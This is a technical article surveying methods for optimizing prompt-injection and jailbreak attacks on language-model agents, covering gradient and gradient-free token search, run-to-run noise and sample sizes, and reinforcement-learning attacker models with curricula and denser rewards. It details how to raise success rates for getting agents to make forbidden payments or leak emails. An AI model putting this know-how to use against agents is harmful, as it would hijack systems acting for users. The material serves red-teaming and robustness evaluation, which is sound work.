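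Nurlanov and colleagues found the same pattern in chat jailbreaks of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. With the same compute budget of 250,000 evaluations, the core of their random search succeeded 42 percent of the time and GCG 45 percent, a difference within the margin of error. They then raised their own figure to about 80 percent, mostly by changing how they chose the final prompt. They kept a varied sample of candidates from the whole search and used a classifier to see which ones produced harmful answers, instead of taking the candidate with the lowest loss. Relying on loss as a surrogate for success had therefore limited their search more than the lack of gradients.

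These two chat experiments had a horizon of 1 and involved no tools. Nothing blocked the gradient, but it still gave no clear advantage in proposing tokens.

The ablations also suggest that TAP outperforms GCG because it proposes meaningful text, not because it works without gradients. Random token search doesn't use gradients either, yet it performs about as well as GCG. Hofer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from reading the injections. GCG's are mostly strings of unrelated word fragments around the goal, while TAP's are coherent instructions.

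In tests of a different kind of gradient-free method on very simple models, the value of backpropagation varied with the task and the length of the prompt. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) trained toy transformers on sequences from simple random processes, so that they could work out from samples what each model had learned and choose prompts accordingly. Their method clearly beat GCG on one process with six-token prompts. With 50-token prompts on the same process, it won on one objective, but GCG was competitive or better on another.

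### Better objectives for the gradient

The disappointing results mostly concern one loss, the log-probability of a fixed string. Gradients of other quantities have done better.

Pandya and colleagues based their loss on attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The loss is low when the model puts most of its weight on the attacker's instruction. A model has over a thousand attention heads, so they used gradients to measure how strongly each head affected the probability of the desired output, and ignored the least influential three-quarters. The search first minimized the attention loss and then switched to ordinary GCG.

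They tested the method on models trained with SecAlign, a defense that teaches a model not to follow instructions found in data. With a 20-token budget, the method raised the success rate from 32.5 to 75 percent on a Mistral model and from 12.5 to 20 percent on a Llama model. With 25 tokens, it raised the Llama rate from 32.5 to 57.5 percent. Each rate comes from only 40 examples, and the attacker's goal was again to make the model print one word. Both searches used gradients to propose tokens, so the gain shows that a better loss helps. The test doesn't show whether random proposals would have worked equally well with that loss.

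When attacking an agent, the natural thing to aim at is the agent's own reasoning. Zhang, Yang and Li (2025) point out in *UDora* that a fixed opening sentence often doesn't match how an agent writes before it acts. Their method records what the agent writes, finds where the name of the attacker's chosen tool would fit best, and inserts it there. It then uses gradients to make the inserted name more likely, runs the agent again, and repeats these steps on the new reasoning.

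On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool results, UDora's best single mode succeeded in 93 percent of cases against Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 77 percent for GCG with a fixed opening. The paper's headline figure of 99 percent counts a case as a success if any of several settings worked. The advantage was larger, at 57 percent to 15 percent, in WebShop, a simulated store where the target had to choose the attacker's product.

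UDora's advantage depends on the conditions, though. In *Pair-Aware Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran UDora and GCG on InjecAgent with random sampling in the target and no head start for the optimized string. On Llama 3.1 8B, UDora reached 45 to 48 percent and GCG reached 31 percent. On Qwen3-8B, neither exceeded 5 percent.

It is also unclear how much of UDora's success comes from gradients. Zhang and colleagues attacked an email agent built on GPT-4o, a closed model, using only the token probabilities that OpenAI's service returned. They kept UDora's way of scoring positions in the reasoning, dropped the gradient, and still got the agent to disclose private emails. The case study reports no success rate, but it suggests that UDora's objective can be useful without gradients.

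### Combining the two kinds of search

The best evidence that gradients can add something on agents comes from Xu and colleagues. They split a 25-token string into two parts and assigned each part either a gradient-guided search or a gradient-free one. The gradient-free search samples tokens from a probability distribution for each position, keeps the samples with the lowest loss, and shifts the distribution toward them. In the combined versions, the search for the first 10 tokens runs before the search for the last 15. On InjecAgent, the four arrangements had these success rates:

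| Search method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 52% | 4% |
| Gradient-free only | 57% | 2% |
| Gradient, then gradient-free | 55% | 3% |
| Gradient-free, then gradient | 100% | 34% |

The two methods again perform about equally when used alone. Broad exploration followed by gradient refinement works far better than either, while the reverse order gives no benefit. One plausible explanation is that local gradients become useful once another method has found a promising region.

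The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the two stages differ in more than where their proposals come from. The gradient stage optimizes a loss based on what the target wrote in a recent run, as UDora does, while the gradient-free stage uses the probability of a fixed target string. Some of the gain could come from the better loss. Reversing the order also changes which part of the string each method controls.

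Gradient methods may also be stronger than standard GCG suggests. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested new optimization algorithms, starting from a library of 33 existing ones. On the development task, which was to force a model to output random tokens, the strongest existing method was a descendant of GCG, although the library also included gradient-free searches. The agents' best algorithms, which mostly recombined known gradient techniques, then made a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist injections print a chosen word in all 50 test cases. The best earlier method succeeded in 82 percent, even after automated tuning. An attacker with the weights of Qwen3-4B could therefore probably do better than GCG's 24 percent, though *Claudini* tested single answers, not episodes.

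### Is the problem the search or the episode?

In Hofer and colleagues' experiment on AgentDojo, GCG's gradient never had to cross a tool call, so its poor results can't be attributed to tool calls breaking the chain of derivatives. GCG optimized a sentence in the target's first reply, and TAP's judge also scored only that reply. The rest of the episode mattered only in the final test. GCG must therefore have done worse than TAP largely because of the search for tokens, the choice of surrogate, or both.

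Long episodes could still have lowered the success rates of both methods. Hofer and colleagues' best success rate was 45 percent, well below the 80 percent or more that jailbreak papers often report. They attribute the difference to the need for exact tool calls, which is plausible, but the jailbreak papers also use different models, goals and budgets. The other agent experiments provide even less evidence about the effect of episode length, because both Zhang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues count an InjecAgent case as a success at the first malicious tool call.

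None of these experiments varies the length of the episode while holding everything else fixed. In the office example, a tester could keep the same target model, document and forbidden payment, and add harmless invoices so that the payment came 5, 15 or 29 steps after the document. Running gradient-guided and random proposals at each length would show whether gradients help in short episodes but not in longer ones, or never help much. The test would also need larger target models, because those attacked with gradients in these agent experiments had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a model that small may fail to complete a long task even when the injection has worked.

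## How many episodes does it take to tell two inputs apart?

An optimizer with no usable gradient can still compare two candidate documents by running episodes with each and counting the payments. Because outcomes vary from run to run, it is comparing two estimates. The number of episodes it needs depends on how much identical runs vary and on how small a difference it has to detect.

### Where the randomness comes from

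The most familiar source of randomness is sampling, in which the target model picks each token by a random draw. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which in theory makes it deterministic.

In practice, identical requests still give different results. Computers round their arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order can change with the hardware and with the other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher.

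Tools also add variation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on a set of command-line tasks under six limits on memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, the infrastructure error rate was 5.8 percent, partly because the system shut down any task that briefly used too much memory. With no limits, the error rate was 0.5 percent and the model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher. Anthropic has also noticed success rates changing with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured this effect.

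Outside content can change too. Terminal-Bench (2026) reviewed its 89 command-line tasks and found nine that depended on external material that had changed since the benchmark was built. AgentDojo avoids this problem by simulating its inboxes and bank accounts.

Running more episodes averages out the randomness of sampling, but it doesn't correct for different test conditions. If a tester runs one document in the afternoon and the other at night, server traffic may cause part of the difference in results. Alternating between the two documents is a simple fix.

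### How one word changes an episode

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents token by token. In one case, an agent built on the open model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run then searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

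The agent loop amplifies small differences like this one. A different phrase can lead to a different tool call, which returns a different result, and the two runs then work from different information. For one of the agents, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 under the usual temperature setting and at token 56 at temperature zero. Across the agents, the first difference typically came within the first 1 percent of the trajectory.

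A choice made much later can also have large effects. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work in real business software. In one 398-step episode, the agent should have created a customer record for a company but created one for its contact person. It then attached invoices and a payment to the wrong record, and a balance report seemed to confirm that everything was in order. The record was worth one point out of 33, but the agent lost ten because of the mistake.

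### How much do identical runs vary?

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models, each in two agent programs and at two temperature settings. They gave each of the 12 combinations the same 500 software problems ten times, for 60,000 trajectories. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Many papers report a single run, so an apparent improvement of 2 or 3 points may be entirely due to chance.

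Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the standard deviation between runs and sometimes increased it. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points in several combinations. Temperature zero also changed how well some agents performed. One agent solved 31.4 percent of the problems at its usual temperature and 20.4 percent at zero. A tester who chooses temperature zero hoping for repeatable results may therefore be testing a noticeably different target.

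An attacker faces much more noise than these figures suggest, because each score is an average over 500 problems. When an attacker tries one document on one task, each episode gives a 0 or a 1. If the true success rate is 5 percent, the standard deviation of a single result is about 22 percentage points.

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's average score can stay steady while its results on individual cases vary. The same coding agent ran five times on 32 test cases, and its overall score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point on a 100-point scale. Yet only 15 cases passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 gave mixed results. An injection that works only some of the time also produces mixed results.

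Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied one task in more depth in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. Their agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the chance that the finished program ranked a delayed flight above a punctual one. They combined three agent programs with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The pairings' average scores spanned 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation within a pairing, which was 0.0107. When they compared two agent programs on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. Telling apart the agents on one model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. These numbers are specific to this task, but comparing options with three runs each is common.

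### Comparing two documents

Suppose document A leads to a payment in 5 percent of episodes and document B in 8 percent. That is a large improvement for an attacker, since B works more than half again as often. A standard formula gives the number of episodes per document needed to detect the difference:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good documents to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning that it detects a real difference of this size four times in five. With rates of 0.05 and 0.08, the formula gives

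n = 7.84 · (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,050

so the comparison takes about 2,100 episodes in total. If each episode lasts five minutes and they run one after another, that is a little over a week.

The gap between the rates enters as a square, so small improvements are very expensive to confirm and large ones are cheap:

| Success rates compared | Episodes per document |
|---|---|
| 5% and 50% | about 12 |
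| 5% and 20% | about 72 |
| 5% and 8% | about 1,050 |
| 5% and 6% | about 8,150 |

With six episodes per document, A and B tie 52 percent of the time, usually because neither produces a payment. B leads 31 percent of the time and A 17 percent. Hofer and colleagues ran six episodes per injection, which is enough for their averages over 1,920 total episodes but far too few to rank two similar injections on one task.

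An optimizer can work with less certainty than a scientific claim requires. If it keeps the better document more often than the worse one, it makes progress on average, even if many of its decisions are wrong. Noise still slows it down, because many of its steps fail to improve the document or make it worse.

### Why the best score is too high

Most searches compare far more than two candidates, which makes the winner's score misleadingly high. If 100 documents all have a true success rate of 5 percent and each is run for 20 episodes, a document produces one payment on average. The best of the 100 produces about four by luck, for an apparent success rate of 20 percent.

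The same thing happens when the candidates do differ. A high score can come from a good document or from good luck, and picking the highest score favors both. Luck makes up a larger share of the winner's score when there are more candidates and when each one gets fewer episodes. A search that stops as soon as a candidate passes a threshold has the same bias, since a lucky streak can trigger the stop.

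The remedy is to test the winner again in new episodes and report only those results. Hofer and colleagues do this by separating optimization from evaluation. Retesting corrects the reported number, but it can't recover a better document that the search discarded after an unlucky start.

Selecting the highest-scoring candidates also tends to select those that were scored wrongly. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on data reserved for evaluation, and these included the seven highest-scoring runs. An attacker who relies on a judge model has a similar problem. When Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5, only 29 percent of the attacks their judge counted as successes had actually worked. Running the judge again would not remove an error that it makes every time.

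Choosing the best of several attempts works well when the score is precise. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best of three rule-abiding attempts improved the median result by 0.0081, almost as much as the whole gap between their pairings. They could choose reliably because each attempt produced a finished program that they could score on 100,000 flights. An attack document has no comparable fixed score, so the tester must estimate its success rate from episodes.

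### The cost of a full search

If each of the 204,800 evaluations in Hofer and colleagues' GCG search, 256 at each of 800 steps, were a five-minute episode, running them in sequence would take

204,800 × 5 minutes = 1,024,000 minutes ≈ 711 days

and that allows each candidate only one episode. Among 256 documents with a success rate of 5 percent, about 13 would produce a payment by chance, and the search would have no basis for choosing between them. Giving every candidate the 1,050 episodes needed to separate 5 percent from 8 would take more than 2,000 years.

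Running episodes in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce their total cost. Each GCG step starts from the best candidate found in the previous step, so the steps must run in sequence. Even with 256 copies of the environment, 800 steps would take almost three days.

Five minutes is also a low estimate for long tasks. The agents in *SaaS-Bench* averaged between 140 and 324 steps per episode, depending on the model, and a 175-step episode would have to take less than two seconds per step to finish in five minutes. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench allows eight hours for each task.

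This is the main practical reason why optimizers score short surrogates. GCG's surrogate needs only one pass through the model, so Hofer and colleagues' single-task runs scored roughly 38 candidates per second. The surrogate also has almost no noise because it involves no sampling. However, it measures whether the model agrees to a payment, and a model that agrees may not go on to make it.

TAP's judge scores the target's first response from 1 to 10, so a response that moves toward the attacker's goal earns partial credit even if it would not have led to a payment. This gives the search more information than scoring every failed attempt zero. But the first response is still a random sample, so Hofer and colleagues averaged the judge's scores over several trials.

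### Cheaper comparisons

A search can use fewer episodes by testing every document briefly, dropping the weaker half, and testing the rest more. If it starts with 256 documents and four episodes each, and doubles the episodes per document whenever the number of documents halves, it gets down to one winner after 8,192 episodes. Testing every document 1,050 times would take 268,800 episodes.

Early pruning works better the more the best document stands out. If one document succeeds 50 percent of the time and the other 255 succeed 5 percent of the time, the best one survives the first cut about 96 percent of the time. If it succeeds only 8 percent of the time, it survives about 56 percent of the time, because it usually scores zero like most of the others. Early pruning is therefore good at finding a breakthrough but poor at accumulating the small improvements that usually turn a weak attack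 into a strong one.

Another standard technique is to give both candidates the same random draws. The variance of the difference between two scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

so if the same luck tends to help or hurt both documents, it largely cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the outcomes, separating 5 percent from 8 percent would take about 540 pairs of episodes instead of 1,050. Engineers get this benefit in simulators, where they can expose two designs to the same gusts of wind.

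With agents, the correlation probably disappears soon after the target reads the document. Different documents give the model different probabilities for the next token, so the same random number can select different words. Once the texts differ, the next random number applies to a different sentence, and later to a different tool call. Bjarnason and colleagues' runs diverged early even with identical inputs at temperature zero, so we can't expect a shared seed to keep runs on two different inputs correlated for 29 steps.

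The part of the episode before the target reads the document is easier to share. In the office example, the first six steps don't depend on the document, so a tester who can save the state of the environment could run them once and start every candidate from there. This would save about 15 percent of a 40-step episode, and more when the document comes up later. The result would apply only to that beginning, so the tester would need several beginnings to estimate the overall success rate. Testing both documents on the same user tasks also helps, because neither document can get easier tasks by luck.

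### Optimizing less and sampling more

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) studies how an attacker with a fixed amount of computing power should divide it between improving a prompt and sampling more answers to the prompts already found. Standard GCG uses almost all of its computation to improve the prompt and generates only one answer, at the end, which takes less than 0.01 percent of the total.

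They ran five existing jailbreak methods on four small open chatbots, saved every intermediate prompt, and sampled many answers to each. A separate model scored the answers for harmfulness, and they counted an attack as successful if any answer passed a threshold. One GCG optimization step used as much computation as generating 92 answers of 256 tokens. A step of Geisler and colleagues' REINFORCE version of GCG used as much as 392 answers, and a step of PAIR, an attacker-model method that TAP builds on, used as much as 35.

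Shifting computation from optimization to sampling made the standard methods much more efficient. Stopping optimization early and drawing 100 to 200 answers took the least computation to match the harm that the original methods achieved, cutting it by a factor of up to 100. At equal computation, more sampling raised success rates by up to 37 points. How the samples were spread over the run made little difference.

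Part of the explanation is that success rates overstate what optimization achieved. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently improved on the first prompt. GCG mainly reduced refusals and did little to make the other answers more harmful. Some of the other methods' apparent progress came from sampling again at each step.

These results don't carry over directly to agents, because the compute needed for an optimization step relative to a sample changes. Suppose a 40-step episode takes 40 times as much compute as a chat answer. If the attacker still optimizes a short surrogate but samples full episodes, one GCG step takes about as much compute as two episodes, instead of 92 answers. Optimizing the surrogate then looks much more attractive, provided that it leads to payments. If the attacker instead scores every candidate with a full episode, one step with 256 candidates takes 256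 episodes, so rerunning a promising document takes little compute compared with another step. No experiment of this kind has yet measured the best split between optimization and sampling for long agent episodes.

### When randomness helps the tester

Beyer and colleagues count an attack as successful if it works once, which is a much easier goal than finding the prompt with the highest success rate. Document A succeeds in 5 percent of episodes, so it takes 20 episodes on average to produce a forbidden payment. The chance of at least one payment is 40 percent in 10 episodes and 92 percent in 50. Showing that document B is better takes about 1,050 episodes with each document. A tester who only wants to know whether the target can make the payment can skip that comparison.

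Sampling more answers also reveals weaknesses that a single answer can miss. After 250 GCG steps, Beyer and colleagues got harmful answers from Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, for 20 percent of requests when they sampled one answer per request and 87 percent when they sampled 50. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 37 and 79 percent. Gemma therefore looked safer than Llama with one answer per request but less safe with 50.

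Agents show the same pattern on ordinary work. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents solved 34.4 percent of its problems on a first attempt, 52.9 percent in at least one of five attempts, and only 15.5 percent in all five. On *SaaS-Bench*, keeping the best of three attempts raised scores by about 8 points.

Attacks with similar average success rates can also differ in how many task pairs they work on. Against GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues' single-task and universal versions of TAP had nearly the same average success rate, just under 5 percent. With four optimization attempts, the universal version succeeded at least once on 30 percent of task pairs, compared with about 14 percent for the single-task version. The single-task attacks worked on fewer pairs, but more reliably. A developer deciding which weaknesses to fix would want both the average success rate and the share of pairs with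 at least one success, along with the number of attempts allowed for each.

The benefit of retries shrinks quickly as failures become rarer. If a document works once in 10,000 episodes, 50 attempts have only a 0.5 percent chance of producing a payment, and a search that compares candidates by score will get zero for almost all of them.

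## What can a learner do when almost every attempt fails?

An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning can learn without a gradient through the target, but only if some attempts score higher than others. If every attempt scores zero, the scores don't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Long episodes make this likely because an attack on an agent usually needs several steps to succeed in sequence.

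### How GRPO compares attempts

Most recent work on trained attackers uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each task, the attacker model writes a group of K texts, and the target runs an episode with each one. GRPO then converts the reward rᵢ of each text into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and texts with a negative advantage less likely.

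Suppose K is 8 and one text leads to the forbidden payment. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful text gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. The seven failures' advantages add up to about −2.65, which equals the success's advantage in size. If all eight texts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the eight episodes.

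Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − s)ᴷ and all K succeed with probability sᴷ. The chance that a group is informative is therefore

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

For groups of eight, this is 99 percent when s is 50 percent and 34 percent when s is 5 percent.

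### How conditional events compound

Suppose the forbidden payment depends on five events. The target has to treat the planted text as something to act on, keep the request in its notes while it works through the invoices, choose the payment tool, fill in the right account and amount, and go ahead without asking the user. The probability of all five is

s = P(E₁) · P(E₂ | E₁) · P(E₃ | E₁, E₂) · P(E₄ | E₁, E₂, E₃) · P(E₅ | E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄)

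Each factor is conditional on the events before it, so the events need not be independent. If every factor is 30 percent, then s = 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or about 0.24 percent, and only 1.9 percent of groups of eight episodes are informative. The attacker has to run about 415 episodes for each group it can learn from. This takes about a day and a half if the episodes last five minutes each and run one after another.

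Larger groups don't help with this. With 256 texts per group, 46 percent of groups are informative, but getting each informative group takes about 550 episodes. The attacker still needs about 1/s episodes to find a success, however it divides them into groups.

Partial progress also barely changes the rewards. If the attacker model learns to make the first event certain, s rises only to 0.81 percent, and every attempt still scores zero in 94 percent of groups. Raising all five factors from 30 to 60 percent would multiply s by 32, to 7.8 percent, but the attacker would have to make most of that progress while its rewards hardly changed.

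The few successes give a noisy gradient. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves a limit for the ordinary policy gradient, without GRPO's group comparison. When only successes earn a reward, the average of the single-episode gradient estimates in any direction is at most √s times their typical size. For the office payment, √s is about 5 percent. Averaging over n episodes improves the ratio by a factor of √n, so the attacker needs at least about 400 episodes before the signal is as large as the noise.

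### Getting more out of rare successes

Scarce successes can also make the attacker model stop exploring. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group as *Climbing the Hill*, trained a four-billion-parameter attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model with a defense against prompt injection. With ordinary GRPO, the average reward stayed near zero. GRPO reinforced the wording of the few texts that worked, so the attacker's output became more and more uniform. This is called entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Once the texts in a group are nearly identical, they tend to get the same score, so even fewer groups are informative.

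PISmith, the method, makes two changes to GRPO:

- It adds a bonus for entropy that grows as the average reward falls. The bonus switches off above a cap, because otherwise it would overwhelm the weak reward signal and push the attacker toward incoherent text.
- It multiplies the advantage of successful texts by a factor that grows as successes become rarer, up to about five. A failure rules out only one text among countless others, while a success shows something that works, so the method lets successes outweigh failures.

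The two changes work much better together. Across 13 benchmarks of question answering and document tasks, the average single-attempt success rate was 5 percent with ordinary GRPO, 9 percent with the reweighting alone, 57 percent with the entropy bonus alone, and 87 percent with both. Without the bonus, the attacker stopped exploring before it found enough successes to reweight.

PISmith also worked against agents, but less well in longer tasks. Against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, it succeeded in 95 percent of attempts on InjecAgent, which tests a single decision, and 24 percent on AgentDojo, which requires a complete workflow. Yin and colleagues raised the AgentDojo figure to 52 percent just by training on a wider range of agent tasks, so narrow training data accounts for much of the gap. The longer episodes may also account for some of it.

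Neither change adds information about the target. The entropy bonus rewards all variety, including variety that has nothing to do with the attack. The reweighting amplifies luck along with skill. Two texts that succeed in the same group get the same boost, even if one works in half of all episodes and the other in one in a hundred.

GRPO may also keep finding the same weakness when a tester wants many different ones. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports a similar bias in formal theorem proving, where GRPO mostly reinforced proofs the model was already likely to write and did little to reinforce rare correct ones. This made the model less likely to solve a problem when given many attempts. An extra reward for unlikely correct proofs largely fixed this.

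Another common remedy, which works in mathematics training, is to discard uninformative groups and sample new ones. Yin and colleagues point out that this assumes a reasonable share of tasks are moderately difficult. Against a strong defense, it would discard almost the whole batch. PISmith has a similar limit because it multiplies advantages, which has no effect when the advantage is zero.

### Training against easier targets

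A learner can get its first successes by attacking a weaker model. RL-Hammer (Wen et al., 2025) trains the attacker against an undefended model and a defended one at the same time. In the PISmith tests on Meta-SecAlign-8B, RL-Hammer averaged a 48 percent success rate on single attempts, compared with 5 percent for ordinary GRPO and 87 percent for PISmith.

Joint training can teach the attacker techniques that fail on the defended model. Suppose two of eight texts work on the undefended model and none works on the defended one. If the reward combines both results, the group now produces an update, but it reflects only what works on the undefended model. Chen and colleagues also object that a real attacker can rarely add a weaker model to the system under attack. That matters less for developers, who can test their own agent with any model.

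*Climbing the Hill* trains against one target at a time, in order of increasing robustness. Yin and colleagues used AgentDyn, a benchmark of agent tasks with 560 injection test cases. Their attacker was again a four-billion-parameter model trained with PISmith, and only the target changed between stages. The final targets were two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. The results below use ASR@10, which counts a test case as a success if any of ten attempts works:

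| Training targets, in order | Tested on | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 93.8% |
| Terra | Terra | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 45.0% |

RL-Hammer also scored 0 percent against both Luna and Terra. The attacker trained in three stages succeeded on 69.6 percent of single attempts against Luna and 18.3 percent against Terra.

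The choice of first target made a large difference. The attacker learned to beat GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, with methods that fail on more robust models, so it started the next stage with almost no successes to learn from. GPT-5-nano is a harder first target, and beating it requires methods that also work, at least occasionally, on Luna.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), which gives a model hints while it learns to solve problems, has a formula that helps to explain the difference. If K attempts without help each succeed with probability s, and K′ attempts with help each succeed with probability g, the chance of at least one success is

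1 − (1 − s)ᴷ · (1 − g)ᴷ′

This beats making every attempt without help exactly when g is greater than s. In the office example, four ordinary attempts plus four that each have a 30 percent chance of success would produce at least one success 76 percent of the time, compared with 1.9 percent for eight ordinary attempts. But the formula covers only whether the attacker finds a success. Training against GPT-4o-mini produced many successes, but almost nothing the attacker learned from them carried over to Luna.

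Yin and colleagues propose a test that takes little compute. Before each stage, they pause training, run the current attacker against the next target, and check whether it ever succeeds. Before the Terra stage, the attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts. The attacker that had also trained on Luna succeeded in 1.9 percent of attempts, and on 6.1 percent of tasks it succeeded at least once in ten attempts (ASR@10). Those successes were enough for training to raise its ASR@10 to 45 percent.

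The 1.9 percent average makes the starting point look better than it was. If every task had that success rate, 14 percent of groups of eight would be informative. But the successes came from about 11 of the 180 tasks. If those 11 were about equally vulnerable and the others never produced a success, only about 6 percent of groups would be informative. The formula for informative groups curves downward in the success rate s, so the same average always yields fewer informative groups when success rates differ between tasks.

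Success was rare in this study because the targets were robust, not because the episodes were long. The tasks stayed the same throughout, and the attacker could learn from them when the target was GPT-5-nano. The study therefore shows how to overcome a target's resistance, but it doesn't test whether a similar approach would work when long episodes make success rare.

A curriculum for long episodes could vary their length instead. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) mentions reverse curricula, which begin training close to the goal and gradually move the start earlier. For the office agent, training could begin with a document the target reads just before making its payments, and then move the document earlier. A developer with a simulated office could do this, but an outsider attacking a live system probably couldn't.

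The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* was also useful against models it had never trained on. Its ASR@10 was 47.3 percent against GPT-6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model, and 35.5 percent against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2. Further training against Muse-Spark-1.2 raised that rate to 82.3 percent. A tester may therefore need to build the full sequence only once, and can start from the finished attacker for each new model.

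### How large should the steps be?

Burzyński and colleagues made easier targets by modifying copies of the target model. They fine-tuned the open model until it rarely refused harmful requests, then reduced the change in its weights in stages until it matched the original. This method requires access to the weights, but the tester can make each stage as small as necessary.

The method was tested on chat requests, with a single answer per attempt. For attackers trained on one prohibited behavior at a time, the curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12 combinations of behavior and target. Its rates ranged from under 1 percent to 61 percent, while direct training almost always scored zero.

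The curriculum failed when its steps were too large. When the change in the weights went from full strength to half and then to zero, all three training runs reached the original model and got stuck there. Five equal steps worked, and ten worked no better. Training could also fail if the attacker advanced too soon. It advanced when its average score from a judge model reached a threshold, normally 60 out of 100. With a threshold of 20, one of three runs failed before reaching the original model, while a threshold of 90 nearly doubled the number of training steps.

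Training on a varied set of tasks can sometimes replace a curriculum, but not reliably. When Burzyński and colleagues trained one attacker on eight behaviors together, direct training against gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, reached 56 percent on behaviors left out of training, about the same as the curriculum's 54 percent. The easier behaviors may have prepared the attacker for the harder ones. But against Google's Gemma 4 31B, direct training reached only 7 percent, compared with 44 percent for the curriculum.

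### Giving failed attempts different scores

An attacker could learn from a group of failures if something indicated which of them came closest. AutoInject, the method of Chen and colleagues, keeps the best text so far as a reference. A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, compares each new text with the reference and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to succeed. The reward is a weighted sum:

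R = α · (attack succeeded) + β · (user's task completed) + γ · (probability of beating the reference)

The last term varies even when every attack in a group fails, so GRPO can still compare the attacks. Chen and colleagues adjust γ during training so that this comparison doesn't dominate once attacks start to succeed.

The comparison helped more against the harder target. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, removing it lowered the attacker's success rate from 36.6 to 25.0 percent against GPT-5-nano, but only from 97.7 to 95.1 percent against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano. The comparison also helped little without training, adding only about 2 percentage points against GPT-5-nano when Chen and colleagues froze the attacker's weights.

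This signal is limited because, until an attack works, it depends only on the comparison model's judgments. GPT-4o-mini may choose texts that would persuade GPT-4o-mini, and the target may be quite different. A text that has never worked can even become the new reference because the comparison model chose it.

The reward term for completing the user's task can also mislead the learner. If every attack fails but some episodes complete the user's task, GRPO favors the texts from those episodes, which may be texts that the target ignored. In the full AgentDojo test against GPT-5-nano, the target completed 90 percent of user tasks under attack and 80 percent without an attack, and the attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. The high completion rate suggests that this term had a strong effect, although AutoInject also tries many texts for each task, so some of the completions may be due to chance.

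### Bounding the probability of a rare behavior

In 2025, Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behavior, introduced a different kind of dense reward called the propensity bound. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the lab's work, Schwettmann explains that the reward for very rare behaviors was too sparse for reinforcement learning. The lab therefore sampled responses from a separate proposal model that shows such a behavior more readily, and used them to calculate a lower bound on how likely the target model is to show it.

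The general idea takes two steps. Let π be the target, μ the proposal model, and f(y) a positive score for how strongly response y shows the behavior. Then

log E_π[f(y)] = log E_μ[ f(y) · π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ]

≥ E_μ[ log f(y) + log π(y | x) − log μ(y | x) ]

In the first line, we sample from the proposal model and correct for how much more or less likely the target was than the proposal to produce each response. The second line holds because an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average.

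Suppose one prompt produces the behavior once in a thousand responses and another once in a million. Eight ordinary samples from each would almost certainly all score zero. If the bound is equally tight for both prompts, its values differ by log 1,000, or about 6.9, so the attacker can tell which prompt is better.

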